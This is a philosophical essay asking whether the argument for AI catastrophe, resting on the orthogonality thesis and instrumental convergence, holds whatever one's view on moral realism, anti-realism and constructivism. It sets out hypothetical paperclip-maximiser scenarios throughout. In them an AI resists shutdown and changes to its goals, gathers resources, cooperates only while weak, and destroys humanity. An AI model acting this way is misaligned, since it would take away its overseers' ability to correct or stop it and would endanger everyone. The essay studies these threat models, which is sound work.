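# Making the AI catastrophe argument without taking sides in metaethics

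## What does the argument for AI catastrophe say, and where does metaethics touch it?

According to the argument for AI catastrophe, advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future from people, just by being very capable and pursuing the wrong goal. Metaethics, the study of what morality is as opposed to what it requires, bears on the hope that greater intelligence would prevent this. People who learn more and think harder sometimes become better people, so a machine that far surpassed them might see more clearly what is right and act on it. Those who make the argument deny that anyone can count on this. Many of them add that they can deny it without taking a side in metaethics, and that someone who believes in objective moral truths should be as worried as someone who thinks morality is a human invention.

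### The argument in five premises

The shortest version of the argument is in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) by the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who reject it. It has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

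That is compact, but a reader could fairly ask how likely the bad goals are, why a goal that has nothing to do with people should harm them, and where the badness of the outcome comes in. A fuller version gives each of these its own line:

1. AI may become so capable that people could not stop it.
2. An AI that capable could have final goals that leave no room for human survival or human control.
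3. Given how people build AI, such goals are likely enough to matter.
4. An AI with such goals would have reason to gather resources, protect itself and remove obstacles, which makes the goals dangerous.

So there is a serious risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control.

5. That outcome would be terrible, and people ought to prevent it.

The first four premises lead to a prediction. Only the fifth uses moral vocabulary, and without it the argument doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do. The word "risk" blurs this distinction a little because it suggests that the outcome is unwelcome, but read strictly, the conclusion from the first four premises is only about how probable the outcome is.

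"Capable" in premise 1 means able to achieve goals in many kinds of situation, with no requirement that the goals be reasonable. The classic reason for taking the premise seriously is a passage from 1965 by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Müller and Cannon quote. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every person at every such activity could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Premise 1 is the worry that it might not be. (Müller and Cannon's own complaint is that "intelligence" changes meaning between their two premises, which is one reason to speak of capability instead.)

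### Final goals, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

A final goal is something that a system pursues for its own sake, and the system does everything else for the sake of its final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to give the argument its present form, apparently never defines "final goal" in his book on the subject, according to the blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014).

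The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the region of the universe that it can ever affect. The AI need not dislike anybody. It might buy steel, write software or flatter an investor, but only to get more paperclips, and it would stop as soon as it expected something else to produce more.

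The example rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent with more or less any final goal could have more or less any level of intelligence. The name comes from perpendicular axes, where a position along one doesn't determine the position along the other. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so the skills that would let a machine run a steel company well for human welfare would also let it run one well to make paperclips.

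The phrase "more or less" in the thesis allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon take the phrase to cover such oddities, not to set any ethical limit on goals. That must be right, because the thesis would not support premise 2 if it excluded pointless or wicked goals.

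"In principle" means the combination is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system some particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. He also claims the thesis does not depend on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

So the orthogonality thesis bears on premise 2 but has almost no bearing on premise 3. A paperclip maximiser could exist, but that is no reason to expect one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates defend a claim about theoretical possibility and then use it as if it were a claim about likelihood, which inflates the apparent chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair against anyone who relies on the thesis alone.

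Bostrom adds that an artificial mind need not care about even the things an intelligent alien might. The alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, and a social species might resent free-riders or value its reputation. He also thinks that a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. He made that second point in 2012, and it fits systems whose goals a programmer writes by hand. Developers now train their most capable systems on large bodies of human text and then on feedback. How easily someone could write down a goal is poor evidence about which goals that process will produce, so premise 3 needs evidence about training.

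Premise 4 explains why an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people could still threaten their survival. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means improve the chances of achieving almost any goal. Bostrom describes five such means, and a paperclip maximiser would have reason to seek them all. It has reason to stay on, because it can't make paperclips once it is switched off. It has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to staples, because it would then make few paperclips. Greater intelligence and better technology would each help it make more paperclips, and it needs matter and energy to make them. Human beings are possible threats to the project, and they also, as Bostrom remarks, "certainly constitute physical resources".

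A more modest goal would not obviously remove the danger. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check brings less benefit than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by using extra resources and no other action has a higher expected value, it has no reason to stop.

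Bostrom claims that many agents would pursue these means in many situations, but he allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own final goal to win the trust of trading partners. It might not find expansion worthwhile if it faces rivals of similar strength or can't easily gather resources. Premise 4 therefore relies on premise 1, because the case for unlimited expansion is strongest when nobody can hold the agent back. A weaker paperclip maximiser might behave well, but Bostrom points out that it would do so only as long as it had instrumental reasons to. Once it expected more paperclips from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would immediately change its behaviour.

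### The positions in metaethics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* distinguishes metaethics, which is about what morality itself is, from applied ethics and normative theory, which are about what is moral. Two people can agree about whether a doctor may help a patient to die but disagree about whether the question has a correct answer, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* includes among the field's typical questions whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, and where moral facts come from if there are any.

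Moral realists, as the term is used here, hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A diamond is carbon even if everybody believes otherwise. For a realist, "stealing is wrong" is true in the same way, and a society that saw nothing wrong with stealing would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) lists only two claims as common ground among realists: that moral claims purport to report facts, and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as something that some accounts add. The stricter sense is more useful for thinking about AI, because the hope about wise machines depends on there being moral truths for them to discover.

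Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this independent kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts them by how they deny it. Error theorists think that "stealing is wrong" makes a claim, but that the world contains nothing that could make the claim true, much as an atheist thinks of "God loves you". Expressivists are noncognitivists, who think that the sentence doesn't describe anything. A. J. Ayer, an early noncognitivist, compared it to saying "Stealing!!" in a tone of disapproval. Subjectivists think that the sentence describes the speaker's own attitude. It means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is true if the speaker does.

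Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things. Humean constructivists start from each agent's own values, while Kantian constructivists start from what it takes to be an agent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates the difference with an imaginary, perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to make people suffer as much as possible. Humeans accept that such a person is conceivable and that he would have reason to torture people. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian, argues that nobody can coherently value anything without valuing humanity, meaning the capacity for rationality, in himself and in others. On her view, this Caligula violates a standard that applies to him because he is an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a kind of anti-realism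 or a third option, so it is safer to treat it separately.

### Whether there are moral truths, and whether they move anyone

These positions are all answers to the question of whether there are moral truths and, if so, what makes them true. A separate question is whether recognizing a moral truth motivates an agent to act on it. People easily confuse the two, partly because most people feel some motivation to do what they judge to be right, and partly because a moral truth that didn't motivate whoever discovered it can seem like no moral truth at all.

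Judgement internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has at least some motivation not to do it. If Anna says that breaking her promise would be wrong but feels no reluctance to break it, an internalist will conclude that she is insincere or has not understood the word "wrong". Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which the judgement motivates if the person meets some further condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives several such conditions. Michael Smith requires that the person be practically rational, and James Dreier requires that she be psychologically normal. On these versions, Anna's lack of reluctance is not a counterexample if she is severely depressed.

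Motivational externalists think that someone can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. On their view, when Anna does keep her promise, something besides the judgement helped to move her, such as sympathy or a standing desire to be moral. The test case is the amoralist, who understands morality well but does not care about it. Externalists think such a person is at least conceivable, while internalists have generally answered that an apparent amoralist must be irrational, insincere or confused about moral terms. A paperclip maximiser that could write an excellent ethics textbook but ran its factories without any concern for morality would be a dangerous amoralist.

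Even a judgement internalist usually claims only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can defeat. Universal moral motivation is the much stronger view that moral truth motivates every agent who understands it. The most extreme version is the one J. L. Mackie found in Plato, that knowing the Good is enough to make a person pursue it, whatever his other inclinations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers agree in rejecting the idea that understanding what morality requires would override every other motive.

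Mackie's own position shows that the two questions are separate. As an error theorist, he thought that objective values would have to have the power Plato gave them, and he concluded that there were none. According to the Encyclopedia's entry on moral motivation, it is also a mistake to suppose that realists must think moral facts will motivate everyone who grasps them, regardless of how that person's mind works.

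The questions do bear on each other. One well-known argument against realism has two premises: moral judgements necessarily motivate, and beliefs by themselves never do. The conclusion is that moral judgements are not beliefs, so realism, which treats them as beliefs, is false. Realists have answered in many ways. Peter Railton and David Brink, who are externalists, reject the first premise. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both. Smith accepts refined versions of both and argues that they are compatible with realism. So if we know only that someone is a realist, we know very little about how she expects moral knowledge to affect a person's motivation.

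### Where metaethics enters the argument

Premises 1 and 4 are about what a system could do and which means would serve its goals. Metaethics is relevant to premises 2, 3 and 5.

Premise 2 depends on whether a capable AI could know the moral truth and ignore it. Müller and Cannon observe that the argument needs an AI that is not necessarily ethical, since an ethical one would pose no existential risk unless ending the human species were the ethical thing to do. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser grows more and more capable. Someone who rejects premise 2 on moral grounds has to think that at some point it would give up on making paperclips, or at least on making them at human expense. A realist who thinks so must believe that there are moral truths, that enough capability brings an understanding of them, that this understanding brings motivation, that the motivation is stronger than the old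 goal, and that morality requires the machine to leave people alive and in charge of their own affairs. Realism on its own says only that there are moral truths. Universal moral motivation adds that understanding them brings motivation, and the overriding version that Mackie found in Plato adds that this motivation is stronger than the old goal. A Kantian constructivist has another way to reject premise 2, because on that view an AI might be bound by morality just by being a rational agent, with no separate moral facts for it to find.

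Premise 3 raises the question of whether such an AI would usually come to care about morality, even if it need not, so a looser link between moral understanding and motivation could matter here. Brink is an externalist, but he thinks moral motivation may well be widespread and predictable among humans if sympathy runs as deep in human psychology as Hume believed. If an objector could show that AI systems acquire something similar, the risk would look lower, even without proof that a paperclip maximiser is impossible. Much would depend on where an AI's motives come from. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, but warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Whether systems built by other methods would acquire such motives is largely an empirical question.

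Premise 5 concerns the people who make the argument rather than the machine. "Terrible" and "ought" are moral words, and people with different metaethical views interpret them differently. An error theorist cannot accept the premise as it stands, even if she wants to survive, because she thinks no claim of that kind is true. A subjectivist can accept it as a report of her own attitude, but someone with other attitudes can then reject it without being mistaken. Müller and Cannon make a related argument that anyone who defends orthogonality by holding that no goal is better than another would have to say that extinction is a risk "in my ethics" but may be a fine outcome in someone else's.

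Premise 5 has its plainest meaning for the realist, and on that meaning it could be false, because truths that do not depend on what people want might not favour people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments, for instance within an evolutionary framework, that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this conclusion.

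## How have its defenders tried to keep the argument neutral?

Most attempts at neutrality concern premise 2, the claim that a very capable AI could have final goals that leave no room for people. Defending this premise seems to require a view about whether moral knowledge would change such goals. Bostrom and others have tried to defend it without taking such a view, and whether they succeed depends partly on what "neutral" means.

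### Three meanings of "neutral"

An argument is neutral in its premises if none of them mentions a metaethical view. This is the easiest kind of neutrality to achieve and the least useful, because a premise can contradict a view without mentioning it. For example, "The Earth is more than four billion years old" mentions no religion, but some religious people have to reject it.

An argument is neutral on each view if its conclusion follows whichever metaethical view is true. To check this, we would suppose that the realist is right, then the error theorist, then the Kantian constructivist and so on, and see whether the premises hold each time. The argument would fail if premise 2 were false on even one view.

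An argument is neutral on balance if its conclusion still holds when someone weights the metaethical views by how likely she thinks they are. The argument can fail on one view and still meet this standard if that view is improbable enough. The standard suits a conclusion about risk because risk comes in degrees.

A writer can easily show that an argument's premises are neutral and then talk as if the argument were neutral on each view.

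### Hume's theory of motivation

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume attacks the common opinion that reason and passion fight for control of us, that we are virtuous only so far as reason wins, and that every rational creature ought to govern its actions by reason. The modern hope that a wiser machine would be morally better resembles this opinion.

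According to Hume's own theory, a belief alone never moves anyone to act. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains the modern version by saying that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to fit it. A woman who believes that the last train leaves at eleven will not hurry unless she also wants to catch it. Similarly, if a paperclip maximiser learns that killing people is wrong, Hume's theory implies that it will carry on as before unless it also wants to avoid doing wrong, though the belief might help it predict who will try to stop it.

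Hume's theory would directly support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom claims only that it undercuts one possible objection, that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs which necessarily produce certain motivations. The theory does not rule out every other link between intelligence and goals. For example, the training that makes a system intelligent might also happen to give it particular desires.

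But many philosophers reject Hume's theory. Some of them believe in "besires", single mental states that function as both a belief and a desire. Others accept that a desire comes before every ordinary action but think that a moral belief can produce that desire. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) identifies whether desires must always precede normative beliefs (beliefs about what one ought to do) as the crucial issue for further evidence. This matters for AI because, if a belief can produce a new desire, a paperclip maximiser that learned that killing was wrong might come to want not to kill. A defender who assumes Hume's theory assumes that this can't happen, but the people she most needs to convince think it can.

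A defender who relies on Hume's theory of motivation would not have assumed anti-realism, because externalist realists can accept that theory too. Rosati (2016), in *Notes to Moral Motivation*, points out more generally that accepting or rejecting a premise of the argument from motivation to noncognitivism need not commit anyone to a particular metaethical theory. But Hume's theory seems to conflict with the view that moral judgements are beliefs and also motivate by themselves. Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, explains that Hume's followers seem unable to accept both claims, although she argues that the details of Hume's own philosophy of mind allow it. So a defence built on Hume could be neutral between realism and anti-realism, but it would still take a side about motivation.

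### Bostrom's ways of doing without Hume

Bostrom therefore offers four reasons, in a couple of pages, to think the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The philosopher John Danaher examined his case in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) and again, more sympathetically, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). The earlier post sets out the objection that Bostrom has to answer, which is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs will be, including its moral beliefs, and that accurate moral beliefs motivate an agent to act on them. If so, and if morality forbids some goals, then the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

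**Bostrom replies that a stronger desire could outweigh the moral belief.** An AI might believe it would be wrong to dismantle a city for its steel, and so have some desire to leave the city alone, but still dismantle it because of a stronger standing desire for paperclips. People often act this way. A man may believe he ought to visit his father in hospital, and feel some desire to go, but stay at home to watch television. Danaher doubts the reply because he thinks a moral belief gives its owner a decisive reason, and so would motivate very strongly if it motivated at all. But the man who stays at home may have a decisive reason to visit his father and still lack a decisive motive. Bostrom's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks moral motivation can lose to other desires, as most judgement internalists do, but fails against the extreme view, which Mackie found in Plato, that it cannot.

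The reply also involves conceding that if moral beliefs always brought some motivation, an AI that had them could not care only about paperclips. Even a slight reluctance to kill might be enough to make an AI spare the Earth if it could gather material from many galaxies, since it would be giving up only a tiny share of the possible paperclips. For the AI to kill everyone anyway, its desire for paperclips has to outweigh that reluctance even when the killing gains it very little. Bostrom stipulates a desire of "overriding strength", and I can see no contradiction in such an agent, but stipulating one doesn't show how often training would produce it.

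An intelligent system might be very good at finding means to its ends without forming the beliefs that would motivate it. In 2012 Danaher thought that accurate belief was part of being intelligent. By 2014 he found Bostrom's point harder to defeat, and he compared it with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors whatever helps genes survive, which true beliefs may not always do. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make steel needs true beliefs about furnaces but may not need any about duty.

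I think Bostrom's reply is sound as a claim about what is possible, but relying on it would be risky. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing will have processed most of what people have said about right and wrong. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a 2024 defence of the orthogonality thesis, Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone else at saying what one ought to do and at writing ethics papers. Bostrom's reply then rests only on the possibility that such a system would know what people judge to be wrong without forming any moral belief of its own.

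**A system might have nothing like human beliefs and desires.** If so, a theory about how human beliefs motivate would not apply to it. Bostrom suggests calling such a system an "optimization process". This is his weakest reply. He says the thesis would hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, but Danaher objects that this merely restates the thesis. It is also hard to think of a planner that fits the description. Even a chess program has a record of where the pieces are, which works rather like a belief, and a rule for scoring positions, which works rather like a desire.

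Bostrom grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. Even then, he argues, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning while lacking something required for full rationality or for full comprehension of the moral facts. He adds that a superintelligent agent need not even be good at finding means to its ends in every domain.

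Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for any that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, and when Tuesday came he would suffer and mind it as much as anyone. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks readers to grant only that the man could still be intelligent.

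Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that anyone very good at prediction and planning could not maintain such an attitude, so that intelligence in the thinner sense implies rationality in the richer sense. This may be true of Parfit's man, whose indifference fits badly with his other concerns, but it is less clear for a paperclip maximiser, which has no other concerns. Bostrom also uses his definition because he wants to predict what systems will do, and a system that falls short of some standard of rationality could still be powerful enough to change the world. The definition would be a trick only if he used it to show that such a system was sensible.

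A better objection is that the missing faculty might make the agent less capable. According to the online essay *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an AI that wanted to turn everyone into paperclips would have to predict how people would resist. Since morality guides much of what people do, the AI would have to understand morality, and if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, it would stop. The essay admits exceptions, such as an AI so powerful that human resistance makes no difference. It also admits that moral truths might not motivate an AI that grasps them only implicitly.

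The larger gap is between understanding what people believe about morality and understanding what is true about it. An atheist can predict who will be in church on Sunday. Someone predicting how slave owners would behave in 1800 would need to know that many of them thought slavery was permissible, and would predict badly if she assumed they acted on the moral truth. So an AI could be good at predicting people without having the moral insight that is supposed to change its goals, which is why I think the missing faculty is Bostrom's best reply.

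Bostrom gives the thesis neutral premises and gets some of the way to neutrality on each view. He shows that rejecting Hume isn't enough to refute the thesis. But his replies are only possibilities, and someone can consistently reject them all. She would have to believe that enough capability always brings full moral comprehension, and that this comprehension always produces a motive that overrides every other. On her view premise 2 is false, and Bostrom's paper doesn't show that her view is incoherent.

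### Armstrong's change of vocabulary

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, acknowledges in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the orthogonality thesis is related to the debate about moral realism, but he sets that debate aside. He does so because philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and nobody can currently settle their disputes by observation, whereas he wants to know which motivations people could actually build into an AI. He also hopes that studying artificial agents might shed light on the debate by showing which kinds of agent are open to moral-realist arguments.

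Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die. Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. He doesn't answer directly, but the example suggests that better guidance could help a bomb reach its target without making it object to the target.

He also proposes treating "intelligence", a word with too many connotations, as a synonym for efficiency, the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. This makes the opposing view sound much worse, because it seems plausible that all rational beings of human design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" of human design would accomplish the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

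The contrast shows how much of the hope about wise machines comes from the word "rational". But "efficient algorithm" has connotations too, because it suggests a narrow tool like a chess computer. Armstrong defines something much broader. His human-level AI could argue about religion and politics as well as an ordinary person, and his superhuman AI would write the most successful novels and motivate employees better than anyone else. If doing those things well required some response to moral reasons, a system we called efficient would still need to respond to them.

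Armstrong's version of the thesis is also narrower than Bostrom's. In his version, highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues for this directly, from what designers could build and from machines that only answer questions. These arguments achieve neutrality in the premises more cleanly than Bostrom's do, because they don't rely on a theory of moral motivation. But they don't achieve neutrality on each view, because if highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal, then anyone who thinks that high intelligence guarantees moral behaviour is wrong, whether or not Armstrong discusses her reasons.

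### An agent that asks only factual questions

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, goes further and describes how an agent could plan without making any value judgements. Suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and search for a plan that yielded many. An agent could run the same search without being paid, and carry out the plan it found because it was built to do so.

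The next step uses another idea of Hume's, separate from his theory of motivation. He observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Yudkowsky and his co-editors need only the weaker claim that we can answer some factual questions without first deciding what is good. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether that makes it better to go outside.

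The construction then needs only two parts, one that predicts the results of plans and one that selects a plan by a fixed rule. The agent carries out the plan *p* that maximizes E[*N* | *p*], the number of paperclips *N* it expects if it follows *p*. It makes decisions about its own future in the same way. When it considers rewriting its code, it predicts how many paperclips the new code would produce, without evaluating whether the new code would be justified.

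The Arbital article holds that this agent has no view about which values are justified. The agent takes a person apart for raw material because it has worked out that this leads to more paperclips, which may well be right, and not because it has concluded that the person's life was worth little. This answers an objection that arises if the agent is described as having a rival morality in which paperclips are the highest good. If human values really are better justified than the agent's, such an intelligent agent should be able to see it, and if it can't, perhaps there is no such fact.

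A paperclip maximiser's behaviour would be no evidence against moral truth, because its choices depend on its predictions about paperclips and would be the same whether or not there are moral truths. If *B* is its behaviour and *M* is the claim that there are moral truths, then P(*B* | *M*) = P(*B* | not-*M*), so by Bayes' theorem seeing *B* should not change our confidence in *M*. When a thoughtful person considers a moral argument and rejects it, that is at least a little evidence that the argument is bad. But the paperclip maximiser would have considered the argument, if at all, only to predict whom it would persuade.

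There is one exception. If universal moral motivation were true, the two probabilities would differ for an agent that understood morality perfectly well, so its behaviour would count against that kind of moral truth. The article acknowledges that orthogonality contradicts universal moral motivation, which it calls "universalist moral internalism".

Some realists might object earlier, because they think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about what makes people flourish. An agent that investigated every factual question would then learn moral facts too. This barely weakens the construction, because the agent could know exactly how much misery each plan would cause and still choose between plans by how many paperclips they would produce. Its rule for choosing would be the same however much it knew.

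A harder problem is that a real agent can't think about everything. It has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and these choices seem to require some idea of what is worth doing. The argument needs "a bit more" here, according to an unfinished part of the article, which appeals to instrumental convergence. The idea, explained elsewhere in the article, is that an agent can do science well without loving science, because it can choose experiments by asking which would eventually lead to more paperclips. That seems right for experiments, but estimating the value of an inquiry also takes judgement, and the construction assumes that the agent can have good judgement about evidence without having it about morality.

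The article also considers whether this style of argument proves too much. Someone could say that the range of possible minds is so huge that it must include highly intelligent ones that believe 2 + 2 = 5. The article acknowledges that an appeal to the range of possible minds supports only a very weak version of orthogonality. Its reply is that an agent that got its sums wrong would miscount its paperclips and misjudge its steel supplies, while an agent that ignored morality would have no such handicap in making paperclips. This works against the arithmetic example, but it doesn't settle whether ignoring moral reasons would make an agent lose some other ability.

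The factual-questions agent therefore gives the thesis neutral premises, and it fits well with many kinds of realism. By the article's own account, though, it isn't neutral on every metaethical view.

### Acting as if the thesis were true

Danaher defends neutrality on balance, even though he has some sympathy for the other side. In his 2014 post, he says he may be inclined to believe a version of internalism, the view that moral beliefs motivate. But he thinks there are decent objections to both internalism and moral realism, so he can't be sure. Given this uncertainty and the high stakes, he concludes that we should probably proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true.

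I think this modest position is reasonable. It does not require Hume's theory, and the internalist can keep her view as long as she admits that she might be wrong. But it is only advice to act as if a paperclip maximiser were possible. It gives us no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one, just as buying fire insurance gives a family no estimate of how likely a fire is. Danaher also gives no probabilities, so his advice is the same for someone who is almost certain that moral truth has motivating power and someone who thinks this very unlikely, though the two should not be equally worried.

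## Does the argument hold under realism, anti-realism and constructivism?

Danaher's advice to act as if the orthogonality thesis were true is for people who are unsure about metaethics. Neutrality is a stricter standard because the argument has to hold under each view, so we have to check the views one at a time. Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, that a very capable AI could have final goals that leave no room for people. Premise 5, that the outcome would be terrible and people ought to prevent it, can be hard to defend even on views that pose no problem for premise 2.

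### Realism and what it would have to add

Even if killing everyone to make paperclips is objectively wrong, a machine might learn this and do it anyway. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. If "bad" means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments", the AI can work out that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström expects it to disregard the result, because its goal is to win at Go, not to keep the commandments. He expects the same if "bad" means "reduces the world's total of pleasure minus suffering". He allows that the AI would be more likely to heed the result if the Ten Commandments really were the objectively true morality, but he thinks realism alone would not be enough.

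Many realists would agree. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, which we can investigate by observation. On Peter Railton's account, the right action is roughly the one that would best serve the interests of everyone affected, counted impartially. A machine could find out whether building a dam would do that, much as it could find out how much concrete the dam needs. But Railton and David Brink are externalists, so they don't expect the finding by itself to motivate the machine.

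Non-naturalists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch think that moral truths are a distinct kind of truth. For Parfit, the fact that an act would cause someone agony is a reason not to do it, and we can't restate this truth in the terms of psychology or physics. An agent can ignore such a reason, so premise 2 can still be true, although this view looks more threatening to it because a reason seems to bind whoever has it. Parfit calls a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays irrational, and the example works only if there could be such a man. He could also call a paperclip maximiser irrational without denying that someone might build one.

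Timothy Williamson argues that moral statements often express truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, replies that even if this is so, knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do "does not settle what to do". A woman might know that she ought to give away half her income and still wonder whether to do it. A realist could reply that if she still wonders, she hasn't fully taken in what she knows. But if Clarke-Doane is right, an AI could also know what it ought to do without having settled whether to do it, and more moral knowledge would not change that.

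A realist who thinks that moral truth removes the danger therefore has to add four conditions to her realism:

1. **Knowledge:** a sufficiently capable AI would come to know the moral truths.
2. **Motivation:** knowing them would give every capable agent some motive to act on them.
3. **Priority:** that motive would win against the agent's other goals.
4. **Protection:** acting on the moral truths would leave people alive and in control of their own future.

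Häggström has a shorter list, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It combines realism with two further claims. The first, a form of cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is. The second, a form of internalism, is that any such agent that knows the true morality will be compelled to act on it. He uses both terms in a stronger sense than usual. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses "cognitivism" in the ordinary way, for the view that moral statements can be true or false, and "internalism" for judgement internalism.

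Häggström's internalism combines motivation with priority, which makes it easy to overlook how many philosophers accept only motivation. He treats whether people would be protected as a separate question, because what the Tall Order would mean for them depends on what the true morality requires.

He remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws guaranteed that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would push toward the good. The remark shows how strong a claim the Tall Order is, though it isn't an argument against it. The Tall Order covers every sufficiently intelligent mind that anyone could build, so a single paperclip maximiser would refute it.

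A defender of premise 2 also can't dismiss the Tall Order by definition. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is a bit circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is what the Tall Order denies.

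Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of possible endpoints. For example, reflection might eliminate confused or self-defeating goals and leave several others. Premise 2 would then be true as long as pursuing at least one of the remaining goals left no room for people.

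### Could an AI know the moral truth?

An AI clever enough to take over the world would surely know calculus and that a bachelor can't be married. We know such things by reasoning rather than observation. Some realists think moral truths are similar, so an AI that can reason its way to truths about numbers and possibilities should also be able to reason its way to truths about right and wrong. They think it would be odd if its general ability to reason failed only on moral questions.

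One difference between mathematics and morality is that a mistake in mathematics tends to conflict with other things we believe. Someone who denied that 7 was prime would also have to deny something about division. It is much less clear that someone who cares only about his own caste must contradict himself. If several moral outlooks are consistent, an AI that reasons well could end up with any of them, depending on where it started.

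A realist may reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions. Some people who had never thought about animals come to see, on reflection, that an animal's pain matters, and this feels more like noticing something than like making their beliefs consistent. A better reasoner might notice more. But the realist has to explain where this ability comes from and why a machine would have it.

The philosopher Sharon Street has raised a version of this problem against realism about human values. If we can explain our moral beliefs by evolution and culture without mentioning moral facts, it would be a striking coincidence if those beliefs matched the moral facts. The same problem arises for AI systems, which developers train to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly. If moral facts had no influence on the text or the ratings, it is hard to see how they could have influenced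 the AI.

Realists who believe people have moral knowledge must already have some answer to Street. That answer may also apply to AI systems that learn from human writing, because they could start with roughly human moral views. Lu thinks that if some moral claims are true for everyone, humans and AI systems capable of moral reflection could converge on some of them, at least until AI greatly surpassed people in moral ability. This is some reason for optimism about moral knowledge, but it applies least well to the very capable systems that premise 2 is about.

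Lu denies that today's language models engage in moral reasoning at all, arguing that they produce plausible moral sentences by predicting the next piece of text and can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. This is not very convincing. Lu's own standard depends on what a system can do, not how it does it, so the fact that a model works by prediction doesn't settle the question.

Naturalists have less trouble explaining moral knowledge, since an AI could study natural facts about morality as it studies anything else. That makes the knowledge condition fairly plausible, but it doesn't support the motivation condition.

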